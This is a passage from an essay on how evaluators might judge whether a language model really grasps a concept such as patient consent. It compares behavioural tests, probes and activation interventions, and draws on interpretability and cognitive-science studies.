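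This suggests how the same model could score 55% and 96% on the consent test. It might contain one mechanism that looks for signatures and another that checks what the patient understood, with the plain prompt favouring the first and the better prompt the second. Evaluators could test this by disabling the signature mechanism and giving the plain prompt again. If the score rose to 90%, the other mechanism must have been there already, since the prompt would have contained no new help.

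Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success in behaviour can't reveal whether a model relies on a unifying mechanism or many shortcuts. That is a little too strong, because well-chosen minimal pairs can expose many shortcuts. But behavioural tests will all miss a shortcut that no tester has thought of, whereas an internal search might find it.

### When an intervention fails

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied how four open models represent hierarchies, such as Tokyo's place in Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. They kept only items that the models got right in a multiple-choice test. For each item, they compared reading with intervening by checking whether they could read the parent category from the model's activations, and whether they could change the model's prediction by subtracting the direction for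 the old parent and adding the direction for a new one.

In Llama 3.1 8B, reading succeeded 75% of the time on average, and editing 56%. Edits in random directions of the same size worked only 0.14% of the time, so the edits weren't succeeding just by disturbing the model. In Qwen3 14B, by contrast, Sakata and colleagues could read the right parent for organisms 80% of the time but change the prediction only 12% of the time.

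Qwen3 14B had answered these same items correctly, so it probably did use what it had learned about organisms, but relied on something other than the directions the researchers had found. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also notes that the effects of such interventions vary a good deal between concepts, prompts and datasets.

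A successful edit can be more revealing, especially if it also changes the model's answers to related questions. When Sakata and colleagues changed the country of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco inside Llama, the model also came to rank Northern Africa above Western Asia, and Africa above Asia. Across similar edits to locations, the country changed as intended 30% of the time, the region 56% and the continent 63%. Since the continent changed more often than the country, the model probably wasn't inferring the region from the country and then the continent from the region. A similar result for consent would still interest anyone who thinks that having a concept involves drawing the right inferences. If evaluators altered only the model's representation of whether the patient had been threatened, its answer about whether the surgeon may proceed should change, but not its answer about whether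 the patient heard the risks.

### Control of a concept before prompts can reach it

Interventions can also bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Park, Okawa and colleagues (*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, 2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue circle, which the models had never seen. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. But when the researchers added or subtracted the internal components for colour and size, every run could produce small blue circles from about 6,000 steps.

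Before that point, the interventions didn't work either, which is a good reason to think that they revealed the models' control of colour and size and didn't supply it. Park and colleagues also took the part of the finished model that processes the prompt and put it into earlier versions. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same point in training as the interventions, so the earlier versions had mostly lacked a connection between the prompt and an ability they already had.

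In another experiment, with photographs of celebrities, a model never learned to produce women in hats from ordinary prompts in two million training steps, but interventions made it do so. For the circles, though, asking for a blue bluer than any in the training pictures worked just as early in training as intervening did. An evaluator who had tried enough strange prompts would have found the same hidden ability without access to the model's internals.

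These were image generators, mostly trained on toy data, and the evidence from language models is more mixed. When Hofstätter and colleagues hid abilities in language models, fine-tuning recovered them but altering the models' internal activity did not. Other researchers have looked for directions in a model's internal activity that have the same effect as a better prompt. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) activates a feature related to reasoning at the first step of an answer, and compares the result with those of a direct prompt and a request to reason step by step. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) studies OLMo 2 7B, which responds very differently to a story depending on whether the text explicitly states what a character knows. The paper extracts the difference in internal activity between the two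 kinds of story and adds it while the model reads.

If pushing a model's activations along a single direction has the same effect as a long, helpful prompt, the prompt's wording can't have been essential. But the direction might come from labelled examples, so evaluators would have to check that it doesn't simply push the model towards the right answer.

### Do models organise concepts as people do?

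Researchers have also compared the internal structure of models' concepts with people's. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and recorded its internal activity as it was about to name the object. The relations between the resulting representations matched human judgments quite well. A simple calculation on the representations sorted objects into people's categories, such as animals and food, with about 91% accuracy. The representations also helped predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the objects.

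The match was weaker when people picked the odd one out of three objects. The representations predicted people's choices 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and agreement between people sets a limit of about 68%. The largest gaps were in colour and texture. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* also acknowledges that models may not use these representations when generating ordinary text.

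Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a similar divide with abstract words such as "justice". They asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for each word, a task psychologists had already given people. Models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned feelings less. No model's pattern of answers correlated with the human pattern above about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. But when the researchers asked models to *rate* words for qualities such as emotion, the best correlation was about 0.76, not far below the human limit of 0.87.

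In two Gemma 3 models, Chlapanis and colleagues found features that correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8 on most of these qualities. On some qualities, a feature matched the human ratings better than the model's own stated ratings did. Choosing the best match from many features inflates the correlations a little, as choosing the best of many prompts inflates a score, but luck alone could hardly produce correlations that high across 751 words. The features weren't specific to one quality, and some also responded to unrelated words.

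Two other studies found partial matches between models and people. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that models resemble people on some dimensions of meaning but not others. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) finds that people keep associations, definitions and categories as distinct structures, and suggests that some models may not capture that full range.

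A close match would make it more reasonable to expect a model to extend a concept to new cases as people do. A poor match is harder to interpret, because people blind from birth also differ from sighted people in what they know about colour, yet still have the concept of red. Consent depends much less on how things look, so a poor match on colour and texture is little reason to doubt that a model grasps the concept of consent.

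### Which concept does a feature stand for?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers can't identify a model's mental states by looking inside it unless they also study its behaviour in many settings. Their argument is about beliefs, desires and intentions, but much of it carries over to concepts.

Some researchers have looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents truth. They train a probe on sentences labeled "true" or "false", and if it works on new sentences, they infer that the model represents truth. But most true sentences in such a collection are also widely believed by experts, so the probe may have detected expert belief instead. One early truth probe, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed when other researchers tested it on sentences containing "not", so it had not detected truth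 in general. Later work has found directions that work better on negated sentences.

A feature that responds to valid consent might instead represent "the doctor did nothing wrong" or "a court would uphold this". To tell these apart, evaluators need cases where they differ, such as a careful doctor whose patient was secretly under threat from a relative. Evaluators would use the same minimal pairs to test the model's answers, and they have to decide what the concept covers whichever method they use.

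Some distinctions also depend on how a state behaves as circumstances change. Friedman and Duede contrast believing something with accepting it for practical purposes, as a lawyer might accept a client's story. Both states guide action, so a probe could easily confuse them. Philosophers tell them apart by changing the evidence and the stakes. A belief should respond to the evidence, whereas an acceptance may change when only the stakes do. In the consent test, a model might judge that a patient has consented, or might only be going along with a note that says so. Evaluators could add evidence against the note and see whether the model's verdict changes.

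Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with research on electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in the electric field around their bodies. Scientists studied the fish's responses to signals that covered the whole body, and missed a filtering mechanism. They found it only after watching the fish hunt and realising that prey produces much narrower signals, because until then they hadn't known what to look for.

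This is a convincing argument for studying behaviour first, but not for stopping there. After watching the fish hunt, the scientists still had to look inside to find the filter. Friedman and Duede accept that interpretability has value, but they report a stronger view from Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who hold that its results are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting mental states. Cappelen and Dever imagine a module that constrains what the brain does without being part of its neural circuitry, so studying firing neurons would not reveal it. That seems less of a worry for a language model, whose output depends entirely on its inputs, its weights and the sampling procedure. But a search for single features could still miss a pattern in how the model's parts work together.

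### Looking behind the 96%

For the consent test, the most useful comparison is between the model's internal activity under the plain prompt and under the winning prompt. The evaluators could look for a direction in that activity that separates valid from invalid cases, check it on minimal pairs, and then test how changing it affects the model's answers.

| What the evaluators find | What it suggests about the 96% |
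|---|---|
| The direction follows consent under both prompts, but controls the answer only under the winning one | The prompt connected the answer to a distinction the model was already drawing |
| The direction follows consent only when the prompt contains a checklist | The model drew the distinction with the checklist's help |
| The direction that controls the answer follows signatures, even where these and consent diverge | The score depends on a shortcut |
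| No direction follows consent | Very little, since the model may represent consent in a way the method can't detect |

Unlike the scores alone, this comparison can separate the first two rows. But outside evaluators often can't make it because companies don't release the weights of many leading models.

Even complete access to a model's internals wouldn't settle the matter on accounts of concepts that require a suitable history or a place in a community, because the activations contain neither. In the second half of Burge's arthritis thought experiment, the same man grows up among people who use "arthritis" for pains in the thigh as well. Nothing inside him is different, but Burge argued that he would have a different concept, and that his belief about his thigh could then be true. If Burge is right, two models with identical weights could differ in what they mean by "consent". To find out,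 an evaluator would have to know what text each model learned from, what its training rewarded, and which community's usage determines what it means by the word.
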